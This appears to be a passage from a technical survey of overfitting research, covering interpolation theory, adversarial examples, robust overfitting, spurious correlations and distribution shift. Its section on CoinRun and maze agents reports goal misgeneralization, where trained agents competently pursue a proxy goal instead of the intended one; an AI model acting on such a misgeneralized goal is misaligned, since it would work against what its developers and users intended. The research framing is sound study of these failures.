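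They also proved that an exact fit can have the lowest test error in a simple kernel model. One part of the kernel learns a linear rule, and the other lets the model fit random labels. If the linear part is too strong compared with the other, test error eventually rises and early stopping helps. If it is weaker, test error keeps falling until the model fits the data exactly. At the boundary, the exact fit has the lowest error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. But the proof assumes that the dimension grows in proportion to n, and it does not explain how a deep network would reach a similar balance.

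### Why dimension matters

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that in any fixed odd dimension, the excess risk of an exact fit with the Laplace kernel stays above a positive constant as the sample grows. This holds for every kernel width, including one chosen after looking at the data. They expect the same in even dimensions.

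The proof treats wide and narrow kernels separately. In d dimensions, n random points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is wide compared with this spacing, the fitted function is smooth on that scale, so a function that is off by 1 at a training input must also be off throughout a small ball around it. Each ball has a volume of about 1/n, and there are about n of them, so together they occupy a constant share of the space. If the kernel is narrow, the fitted function falls back toward zero between the training inputs and misses the true pattern there. The two cases overlap, so together they cover every kernel width.

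Fitting noise adds less error in higher dimensions because a prediction can average over more neighbors. The straight-line fit in one dimension averages two labels. Its equivalent in d dimensions averages the labels at the d + 1 corners of a simplex (a triangle for d = 2, a tetrahedron for d = 3). Noise then adds 2σ²/(d + 2) to the error on average, which is 0.67σ² for d = 1, 0.17σ² for d = 10 and 0.02σ² for d = 100. The overfitting is tempered in every case, but in high dimensions the added error may be too small to notice.

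The harm can start well before a function fits the training data exactly. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to functions that overfit without fitting the data exactly. If a function's training error is below the noise variance σ² by some fixed percentage, and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the smallest norm that allows an exact fit, then its excess risk is at least a constant times σ², however large the dataset. This covers gradient descent that stops late and penalties too weak to prevent overfitting. The paper also proved a similar result for the kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks.

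*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, from February 2026, extends this to many more norms and loss functions. A Sobolev norm of order k measures the size of a function and of its derivatives up to order k, so functions that bend sharply have large norms. The theorem covers every exact fit whose norm is within a factor γ of the smallest possible. With high probability, all of them have an excess risk of at least

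C · γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where p sets how the norm averages over inputs, k must lie between d/p and 1.5d/p, and C does not depend on n. For d = 3, p = 2 and k = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling the permitted norm weakens the bound by a factor of 64. An exact fit with a much larger norm might therefore still be harmless.

### Harmless fits with narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues constructed such fits in fixed dimension. They took an ordinary smooth kernel k and added a narrow spike of height ρ:

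k(x, x′) + ρ·s(x, x′),

where s equals 1 when x = x′ and falls to almost zero at very short distances. Because the training inputs are further apart than the width of the spike, the addition changes only the similarity of each training input to itself. The weights a that fit the labels y therefore solve (K + ρI)a = y, where K holds the similarities under k. Ridge regression with penalty ρ has the same equation.

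At nearly every new input, the spikes contribute nothing, so the prediction is the same as ridge regression's. At the ith training input, the spike adds ρaᵢ, exactly the amount by which ridge regression misses that label. If ρ and the spike width shrink at suitable rates as n grows, overfitting is benign in any fixed dimension, and the error rate is nearly the best possible for smooth targets.

The same idea works for very wide networks with a small change to the activation function. Haas and colleagues replaced ReLU(x) with approximately ReLU(x) + 0.014·sin(100x + π/4) and trained a network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The network fit every point with a sharp spike and predicted almost as well as possible elsewhere, while overfitting made the ordinary ReLU network's predictions worse. Haas and colleagues do not know how to design such activations for more complex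 networks.

In low dimensions, a smooth function that fits a wrong label exactly spreads the error over the surrounding region, while a spiky one confines it to the area close to that point. This complicates the common view that exact fits predict well because training prefers smooth functions.

A spiky method is accurate only if it weights near and far examples correctly. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies classifiers that average all the training labels, weighted by 1/distance^β. Overfitting is benign only when β equals the dimension d. When β is larger, the nearest points count too much, and the classifier is wrong only in regions around mislabeled examples. When β is smaller, the many distant points outweigh the few close ones, and overfitting is catastrophic.

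### One-dimensional networks

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, found that the same exact fit can be tempered by one measure of error and catastrophic by another. They studied the network with the smallest weights among two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width that exactly fit noisy labels at n random points between 0 and 1. They measured error as the average of |f(x) − y|^p, where p = 1 gives absolute error and p = 2 gives squared error.

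For p below 2, the error stays within a constant factor of the best possible, though that factor grows as 1/(2 − p). For p of 2 or more, the error goes to infinity as the amount of data grows.

The curve such a network fits is made of straight pieces. Connecting neighboring points with straight lines would give tempered overfitting for every p, but keeping the weights as small as possible tends to produce fewer bends. Where two successive bends would go in the same direction, the network may extend the lines on either side until they meet in a spike.

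Suppose the true function is zero and four neighboring points have positions 0, 0.01, 1.01 and 1.02 (in units of the typical spacing) and noisy labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. The line through the first two points has slope 100, and the line through the last two has slope −100. If the surrounding labels allow a single bend in between, the network's output follows both lines until they meet at 51. Between the two middle points, its average absolute error is 26 and its average squared error is about 880.

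A spike is tall only if the gaps on both sides of an interval are unusually small. The probability that both are smaller than some small ε is roughly proportional to ε², so spikes taller than h occur with frequency about 1/h². The average squared height is therefore infinite, even though the average height is finite. More data create more chances for an extreme spike, so the mean squared error keeps rising.

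This result depends on uneven spacing. Joshi and colleagues proved that the same networks are tempered for every p when the points are evenly spaced, because a spike can then at most double the height. By contrast, even spacing caused the problem with Runge's polynomial.

Classification also avoids the problem because only the sign of the output matters, so a spike of height 51 counts the same as one of height 1. For labels that are constant apart from random flips, *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that two-layer networks are tempered in one dimension and benign once the dimension exceeds roughly n²·ln n.

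The regime also depends on whether its definition averages the error over training sets. Beyond each end of the data, the network extends the line through the last two points, which can be very steep. This makes the *expected* error infinite even for p = 1, although nearly every training set gives a moderate error. Mallinar's definition uses the expected error, so this case would count as catastrophic.

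### When a stronger signal raises the error

High dimension does not guarantee a small error. In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Li and Sonthalia (2026) analyzed minimum-norm linear regression with d features and n training examples as the ratio c = d/n grows. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, where the variance is 1 + γ. This is different from a spike in a fitted function.

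If the label is the input's component along the strong direction plus noise of variance σ², their formula for the excess risk simplifies to

(1 − 1/c) · (1 + γ) · (c/(γ + c))² + σ²/(c − 1).

With many features per example, the noise term is negligible. The table gives the excess risk for c = 100 without any label noise.

| γ | Excess risk | Excess risk of always predicting zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
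| 1 | 1.94 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 11 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 101 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 1,001 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 10,001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,001 | 0.00000001 |

Strengthening the signal first raises the error and then lowers it. The error peaks near γ = c, at a height of about c/4. As c goes to infinity, overfitting is tempered if γ stays constant, catastrophic if γ grows more slowly than c², tempered if it grows in proportion to c², and benign if it grows faster. If the label depends only on directions perpendicular to the strong one, overfitting is always tempered in this model. If the label depends on the strong component and the remaining input noise with different weights, overfitting can be benign only if the data change between training and testing. Li and Sonthalia report similar transitions in three-layer ReLU networks.

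The catastrophe here is a form of underestimation, in which the fit shrinks the strong coefficient as in Ranade and Sahai's example. The error is the missing part of that coefficient times an input component that grows with γ. The last column of the table shows that the fit always does better than predicting zero and improves steadily relative to that baseline. Ranade and Sahai rescaled the label to variance 1, which removes the rise in error.

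Even catastrophic overfitting in these models therefore produces large numerical errors, not organized behavior. Like the swings of Runge's polynomial, these errors serve no purpose. In Joshi's networks, the largest errors come from accidental gaps between data points, so they would appear elsewhere with a different random sample.

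## Inputs altered by an adversary

A predictor with almost no excess risk can still be badly wrong at inputs that somebody looks for. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misjudges it. For images, attackers may typically change each color value by at most a fixed amount, such as 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's robust error, also called adversarial error, is the share of inputs on which such an attack can succeed:

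P[ some z within distance γ of x has f(z) ≠ y ].

Nobody can search all the permitted changes to a large network's inputs, so researchers measure robust error with a particular attack. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the input in small steps that raise the loss, keeping the total change within the permitted limit. A stronger attack might find more errors.

### Wrong labels within an attacker's reach

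A model that fits its training data exactly returns the wrong label at every mislabeled training input. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that an attacker can therefore cause an error just by moving a new input onto one of these points.

Suppose the data form 100 clusters, each a ball of radius ρ that contains 1% of the inputs and only one true class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. Any two points in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so if a classifier fits a mislabeled example, an attacker can cause an error on any input in that cluster by moving it at most 2ρ. With 50,000 training examples, the chance that a given cluster contains no mislabeled example is (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or about 0.7%, so an attacker can succeed on about 99% of new inputs. Yet ordinary test error can be zero, because a classifier could be right everywhere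 except at the mislabeled points. The general theorem covers every classifier that fits the data exactly. More data make the problem worse because they bring more mislabeled points.

Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem. They took two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise. When the noise was weak, the network could not memorize flipped labels, and test error and adversarial error both stayed low. With moderate noise, it began to memorize them. Test error remained very low, but adversarial error rose rapidly, and most of the successful attacks ended close to mislabeled training examples. On the full MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10, with three standard architectures, adversarial error also jumped as they randomized more labels, while test error grew much more slowly.

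The theorem cannot fully explain these results. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters and proved a lower bound for any distribution on a bounded region. If N balls of radius ρ/2 cover the region and the share of wrong labels is η, roughly (8N/η)·ln N examples guarantee an adversarial error of at least 25%. However, N grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. They roughly estimate that the guarantee would need 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST, but the effect already appears with 50,000.

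No general theorem can close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal proved that, for points spread evenly over a sphere of high dimension d, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and still be robust on almost all inputs. For d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, that is about 19 trillion examples. So the vulnerability of real networks must depend on how they fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the region a network assigns to a wrong label may be narrow among realistic images but wider just outside them, where a small perturbation can reach it.

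The kind of labeling error also matters. In one version of CIFAR-10, human annotators mislabeled about 9% of the images. Networks trained to fit these labels were almost as robust as networks trained on the original ones, while random errors at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. Experiments with random label noise therefore probably overstate the harm from ordinary mistakes.

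### Large coefficients in minimum-norm fits

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the minimum-norm linear fits for which Bartlett, Long and colleagues had proved that overfitting is benign. An attacker who can move an input by a distance α changes the prediction most by moving the input along the coefficient vector θ̂, which shifts the prediction by α‖θ̂‖. The adversarial risk is the expected squared error under the worst such change. It is therefore at least the ordinary excess risk plus α²‖θ̂‖², and at most twice that sum.

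Fitting label noise increases the length of θ̂. If the weak directions have total variance S, fitting a label error of size σ adds a correction to θ̂ with squared length of about σ²/S. The n corrections are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to about nσ²/S. The corrections add little error at random inputs, but an attacker can change the prediction much more by shifting an input along all of them at once.

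Benign overfitting requires S to be small compared with n. If the noise does not shrink as n grows, this same condition makes nσ²/S, and with it the adversarial risk, grow without limit even as the average error vanishes. The next table extends the earlier worked example, which had five strong directions with true coefficients of 1, σ² = 1 and S = 10. A typical input has length 3.9, and the attacker may move it by 0.1.

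| | 100 examples, 10,000 weak directions | 10,000 examples, 100 million weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk without an attack | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| Length of θ̂ | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Largest shift in the fit's prediction | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| Largest shift in the true function | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The larger fit is far more accurate on average but about eight times as sensitive to adversarial changes in the input. In this setting, a global training optimum provably produces extreme outputs close to ordinary inputs, but an adversary must know or find the direction in which to change the input. Hao and Zhang proved a similar result for very wide two-layer networks whose parameters barely change during training.

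They also showed that, under further conditions on the signal and the variances, any ridge penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary risk larger than the exact fit's by a factor that grows without limit. The ordinary risk may still go to zero, but more slowly. The conditions exclude cases like the worked example, in which a few strong directions carry all the signal. In that example, an ordinary regression on the five strong features would be both accurate and robust, if someone knew which five to keep.

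Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved a more favorable result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. If the attacks are moderate, linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs can fit noisy labels and still have nearly the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial risk. Hao and Zhang see no contradiction, because that result holds when the noise level is low.

Both proofs concern particular exact fits. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) examines whether any interpolating method can be provably robust, and notes that earlier results do not rule out better exact fits. In low dimensions, noisy labels limit how much better they can be. Every exact fit, including those Haas and colleagues built with narrow spikes, must equal the noisy label at each training input. If an attacker can reach a thousand training inputs and the noise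 is Gaussian with variance 1, the prediction at the worst of them will be off by more than 3.

### Vulnerability on clean data

Without label noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true coefficient vector, so it is never longer than that vector. Hao and Zhang conclude that the explosion in their theorem comes entirely from fitting noise.

A smaller harm remains. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, analyzed linear regression with noiseless labels and d equally informative Gaussian features. They allowed only attacks perpendicular to the true coefficient vector, which never change the correct answer. With four features per example, a true vector of length 1 and attacks of length 0.4, their formula gives these risks:

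| Predictor | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge penalty tuned for robust risk | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact fit recovers only a quarter of the true coefficient vector and adds spurious coefficients in perpendicular directions. Ordinary risk weights these two errors equally, and a penalty cannot reduce it here. An attacker can exploit only the spurious coefficients, and a penalty shrinks those faster than it harms the rest of the fit. The penalty therefore modestly reduces risk under attack, but neither the exact fit nor the penalized one is much better than predicting zero.

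Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers trained to resist attacks, and in shallow networks that told 1s from 3s in a cleaned version of MNIST. Stopping the networks' training early made them more robust. In the linear classifiers, flipping some training labels lowered robust risk because it prevented training from reaching an exact fit. A tuned penalty worked better, so they do not recommend adding label noise.

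Networks trained on clean data are also vulnerable, for reasons that have little to do with exact fitting. Sanyal and colleagues stress that removing wrong labels does not make a network robust, and they suspect that poor internal features are part of the cause. They constructed problems in which, even when every label is correct, one representation of the inputs leads to a robust classifier and another leads to a classifier that has perfect test accuracy but can be fooled by small changes to the input. Paleka and Sanyal found that human labeling mistakes on CIFAR-10 added little to the vulnerability that networks already had, which suggests that label errors play a limited role in practice.

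### Robust overfitting

Developers can include attacks in the training objective. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that minimize

the sum over training examples of [ max over permitted δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ],

so each example counts at its worst permitted alteration. In *networks trained this way*, the usual advice to keep training turns out to be wrong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the loss on attacked training images kept falling while robust error on test images began to rise, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate. They call this robust overfitting.

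| Dataset | Robust error, limit on each color value: lowest | Same: end of training | Robust error, limit on total distance: lowest | Same: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Early stopping removed most of the damage. With it, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method that people had regarded as a substantial advance and that also depended on early stopping. Weight penalties and two forms of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only extra images labeled by another classifier, combined with early stopping, clearly improved the result on CIFAR-10, to 40.2%.

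Rice and colleagues varied the width of a residual network and saw double descent in robust error. At every width, the final network had higher robust error than the best one from earlier in the same run, but both improved as the networks became very wide. Model size and training time therefore had opposite effects on robust error, although increasing either can bring a network closer to an exact fit.

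Sanyal and colleagues offer part of an explanation. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, then trained one network normally and another adversarially, to resist attacks. The normal network fit every label, while the adversarially trained one missed 997 training examples, 994 of them mislabeled, so resisting attacks did conflict with fitting noise. However, 15% of MNIST's 60,000 labels is 9,000, so the adversarially trained network apparently still memorized most of the wrong ones. Adversarial training also tends to leave unusual but correctly labeled images unfitted, which reduces accuracy on similar test images.

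*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* describes SAFER, a 2025 method that tries to reduce adversarial overfitting by fine-tuning only selected layers and favoring flat regions of the loss. *SORA* (2026) addresses a separate failure of fast adversarial training, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. Researchers also call this failure "catastrophic overfitting," but this meaning is unrelated to the one based on the limit of excess risk as data grow. According to *SORA*, many fast methods avoid the failure only through extensive tuning.

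### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The benefit of width has a possible theoretical basis. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. For a linear predictor it equals ‖θ‖. If L is small, no small alteration can change the output much. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. If a model with p parameters fits n examples with d coordinates, and its mean squared training error is below the noise variance σ² by some amount ε, then with high probability L is at least of order

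(ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough for an exact fit, but a smooth one needs about nd.

The main steps of the proof are short, if the labels are random signs and inputs have length of about 1.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. In high dimensions, such a function is nearly constant on almost all inputs, a property known as isoperimetry. It cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so one of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
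2. Both labels occur often, so the probability that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters of reasonable size can express roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The networks in Zhang's experiments had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. If they fit noisy labels, L would be about 10 or more.

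That figure shows only how the bound scales. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) writes out the constants, and both its version and the original include a factor of 1/512. Even if every other factor is as large as 1, the theorem guarantees L is above 1 on CIFAR-10 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. The same paper extends the result to several other kinds of data, including sequences of dependent examples, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the assumption about the input distribution.

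Bubeck and Sellke also applied the formula to real datasets, which they called highly speculative. They guessed that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. On that basis, a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about a billion.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a model is robust or accurate. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. The sum of these bumps fits random, well-separated points exactly and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it is zero outside the bumps, so it is no use for predicting new data. They leave open how training error, smoothness and robust error on new data are related.

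Hao and Zhang present their theorem as disproving the hope that overparameterization would make benign overfitting robust. The two results are compatible. A linear model has one parameter per coordinate, so p = d and √(nd/p) equals √n, however many features it has. Adding features can spread the noise more thinly, but it can't provide the extra factor of n in parameters that a smooth fit requires. Networks can have many more parameters than input coordinates, so the bound allows them a smooth fit that it rules out for linear models.

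The bound also applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. If the labels contain no noise and the true function is smooth, a small model may be able to fit them smoothly. If the labels are noisy, a developer can avoid the requirement by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as evidence that this works.

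## Data that differ from the training distribution

A change in conditions can expose a model to inputs on which it fails, even if no attacker chose them. The theorems on benign overfitting do not cover this kind of distribution shift. After such a shift, a predictor that had almost no excess risk can be wrong on a large share of its inputs.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background predicts the label well but has nothing to do with what the bird is. Researchers call this a spurious correlation.

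The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The rarest is waterbirds on land, with 56 training images according to *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), or about 1% of the total. Sagawa and colleagues measured both average error and worst-group error, which is the highest error among the four groups.

They passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a linear classifier on those features. They also trained ordinary networks of increasing width to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so blond men are the rare group.

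With ordinary training, larger models had lower average error. The lowest average error on Waterbirds was 4.2%, from a model with 6,000 features that fit its training data exactly. But worst-group error was about 44% at every model size. The worst group, waterbirds on land, is so rare that a 44% error rate within it adds only about half a percentage point to the average.

A common remedy is to give examples from rare groups more weight in the training loss, so that all four groups count equally. This helped small models much more than large ones:

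| Training | Worst-group error, Waterbirds | Worst-group error, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every example, any model size | about 44% | above 50% |
| Extra weight for rare groups, best small model | 26.6% | 25.6% |
| Extra weight for rare groups, models that fit exactly | 42.4% at best | above 60% |

The best small models did not fit their training data exactly. On Waterbirds, the best one had 90 features and misclassified 17.7% of the training images in its worst group. Small models also did badly on the rare groups under ordinary training, so exact fitting did not create the problem, but it did make the remedy ineffective. A strong penalty on the weights, which kept large models from fitting exactly, brought their worst-group error back down but raised their average error.

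### Memorizing the exceptions

A large model can fit the training data either by using the background and memorizing the few birds that appear against an unusual one, or by using the bird itself and memorizing the images in which the bird is hard to recognize. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favors whichever solution requires less memorization, and prove this for a linear model with an implicit bias toward small norms.

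For a rough estimate of the size of the effect, suppose there are 1,000 examples with labels ±1. The background feature equals the label in 990 of them and its opposite in the other ten. The bird feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1. The model also has many irrelevant features, which it can use to correct the score of a single example. A correction of size c adds c²/10 to the model's squared norm. Every example must have a score of at least 1 in the correct direction.

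A model that uses only the background needs large corrections for ten examples and has a squared norm of about 5. A model that uses only the bird needs corrections for much of the dataset and has a squared norm of about 47. The minimum-norm solution therefore relies mostly on the background.

Suppose we delete all but ten of the majority examples. The background then no longer helps predict the label, and a model without the bird feature has to memorize all 20 remaining examples, which takes a squared norm of 2. A model that uses the bird has a squared norm of only about 1.2, so training now favors it. Giving the exceptions extra weight doesn't reverse the preference when the model fits the data exactly, because training still approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which doesn't depend on the weights.

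Sagawa and colleagues tried this on real images, cutting every group to the size of the rarest one. For Waterbirds, that left 4.6% of the training data. Larger models now had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data, with extra weight for rare groups, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

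In simulations, larger models had higher worst-group error only if the exceptions were rare enough and the misleading feature was informative enough compared with the true feature. When the groups were the same size, the largest models did best on every group.

Later work suggests that group sizes are only part of the explanation. *Mind the Tail* (October 2026) compares ways of choosing a small training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave 52.3% worst-group accuracy, and a better mix of groups raised it to 63.7%. With that same mix, choosing easy images gave 64.0%, but choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit of the better mix.

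Group DRO, a method that trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, can also do well on Waterbirds without discarding data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists its worst-group accuracy as 91.4% and its average accuracy as 93.5%. According to Sagawa and colleagues, the method helps strongly regularized networks but not standard ones that can reach zero training error.

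A model can also fail in this way without fitting its training data exactly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which an object's shape determines its label, while its color agrees with the label in a share p of the training data and a share 1 − p of the test data. At p = 0.98, ordinary training reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training distribution but 14% on the test distribution. A predictor that used only shape scored about 85% on both. Relying on color is more accurate on the training distribution, so even unlimited data from that distribution would not correct it.

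### When an exact fit cannot ignore the misleading cue

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings no learning method can both fit the training data exactly and ignore a misleading cue. Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input with label y = ±1 has the form

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise.

The direction μ_c indicates the label in every environment, while the perpendicular direction μ_s indicates it only in some, depending on θ. Suppose 800 examples come from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from another with θ = 0. A robust classifier has to work for every θ between −1 and 1, so it should ignore μ_s.

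When there are far more dimensions than examples, any linear classifier that a method can learn is in effect a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, because the data contain no information about the remaining directions. The signal in each input is weak, so the sum must give an example substantial weight to fit it with a clear margin. All 800 examples from the first environment must therefore contribute, and each adds some of μ_s.

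If every example has equal weight and μ_s is twice as long as μ_c, the misleading cue changes the score about 3.6 times as much as the true cue. In a new environment with θ = −1, where the misleading cue points to the wrong class, the classifier mislabels more than half of the examples.

The theorem covers every linear classifier that fits the data with at least a chosen margin, which can be very small. For suitable signal strengths and a high enough dimension, such a classifier has an error of at least 50% in the worst environment, with a probability of at least 99%. Wald and colleagues require a margin to exclude classifiers that merely add a special case at each training point, as the spiky fits of Haas and colleagues do.

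Exact fits that ignore the cue do exist in this setting. The classifier that uses only μ_c is one of them, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the many others. A different method can still find a robust classifier from the same data, in two stages:

1. Use half the data to train a separate classifier for each environment.
2. Use the other half to choose two numbers, the weights for combining these classifiers. The combination must give positive examples the same average score in both environments.

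In the example, only the classifier from the first environment contains the misleading cue, so the second stage gives almost all the weight to the classifier from the second environment. The resulting classifier can have arbitrarily low error in every environment, but it does not fit the 800 examples from the first environment with the required margin.

Wald and colleagues also used simulations to test five existing methods for removing misleading cues. These helped in low dimensions, but their advantage over ordinary training faded as the dimension grew and the fits became exact. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalize the rate of missed waterbirds across backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the model began to interpolate. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

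The proof covers only linear classifiers on simple artificial data, and the two-stage method requires labels showing which environment each example came from. Within those limits, the proof gives the clearest case in which reaching the global training optimum itself causes failure under distribution shift.

### An agent that runs past the coin

A similar ambiguity can arise in a system that acts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

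Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. It differs from errors that come from fitting noise, because the reward in training was always correct. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so training on more levels of the same kind could not have taught the agent the difference. The behavior was also consistent across repeated training runs, unlike the accidental spikes in Joshi's networks.

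To check what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall." The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, instead gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there.

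They also proposed a formal test of whether a sequence of actions is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal or for a fixed policy that pursues none. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% to a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

Success rates alone can hide this difference. In a later experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected them in 55.50% just by coming across them. The standard agent's small advantage may reflect greater skill at staying alive rather than a tendency to seek coins.

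Langosco and colleagues largely corrected the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, which made the agent much more likely to seek it. This result is now part of the dispute over counting arguments. The coin may not need to be placed fully at random, either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

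The correction was harder in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They kept relying on location until training had spread the cheese over quite a large region. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. It trained on levels with more chests than keys, and when a level had more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it did not need.

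*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same kind of failure on levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal require different actions. Agents that scored poorly on the intended goal had not lost the ability to play, since they generally scored well on the proxy, although no one had trained them on it.

Langosco and colleagues found in experiments that training on a correct reward can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. They argue that such failures could be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent can use all its skills to reach a bad outcome. The wrong goals they observed were based on simple features of the training levels, such as a direction or an object, and the experiments do not show that such goals are usually harmful.

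### Accuracy before and after a shift

Many distribution shifts have much milder effects. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on the original test data with their accuracy on data from a different source. For most pairs of datasets, plotting one accuracy against the other gave points close to a straight line after a standard rescaling. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

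| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected test set, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new locations | 0.536 |

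Accuracy usually dropped after the shift, sometimes substantially, but models that were more accurate before the shift were also more accurate after it. When accuracy after the shift was plotted against accuracy before it, nearest-neighbor classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same lines as deep networks. Longer training, more data and different regularization moved a model along its line, not away from it. So on these shifts, training for longer did not reduce accuracy beyond the drop that the line predicted.

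The pattern has exceptions. On images of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging the results of ten training runs for each model did not remove this variation. The pattern was also weak for some artificial changes to CIFAR-10, such as added pixel noise.

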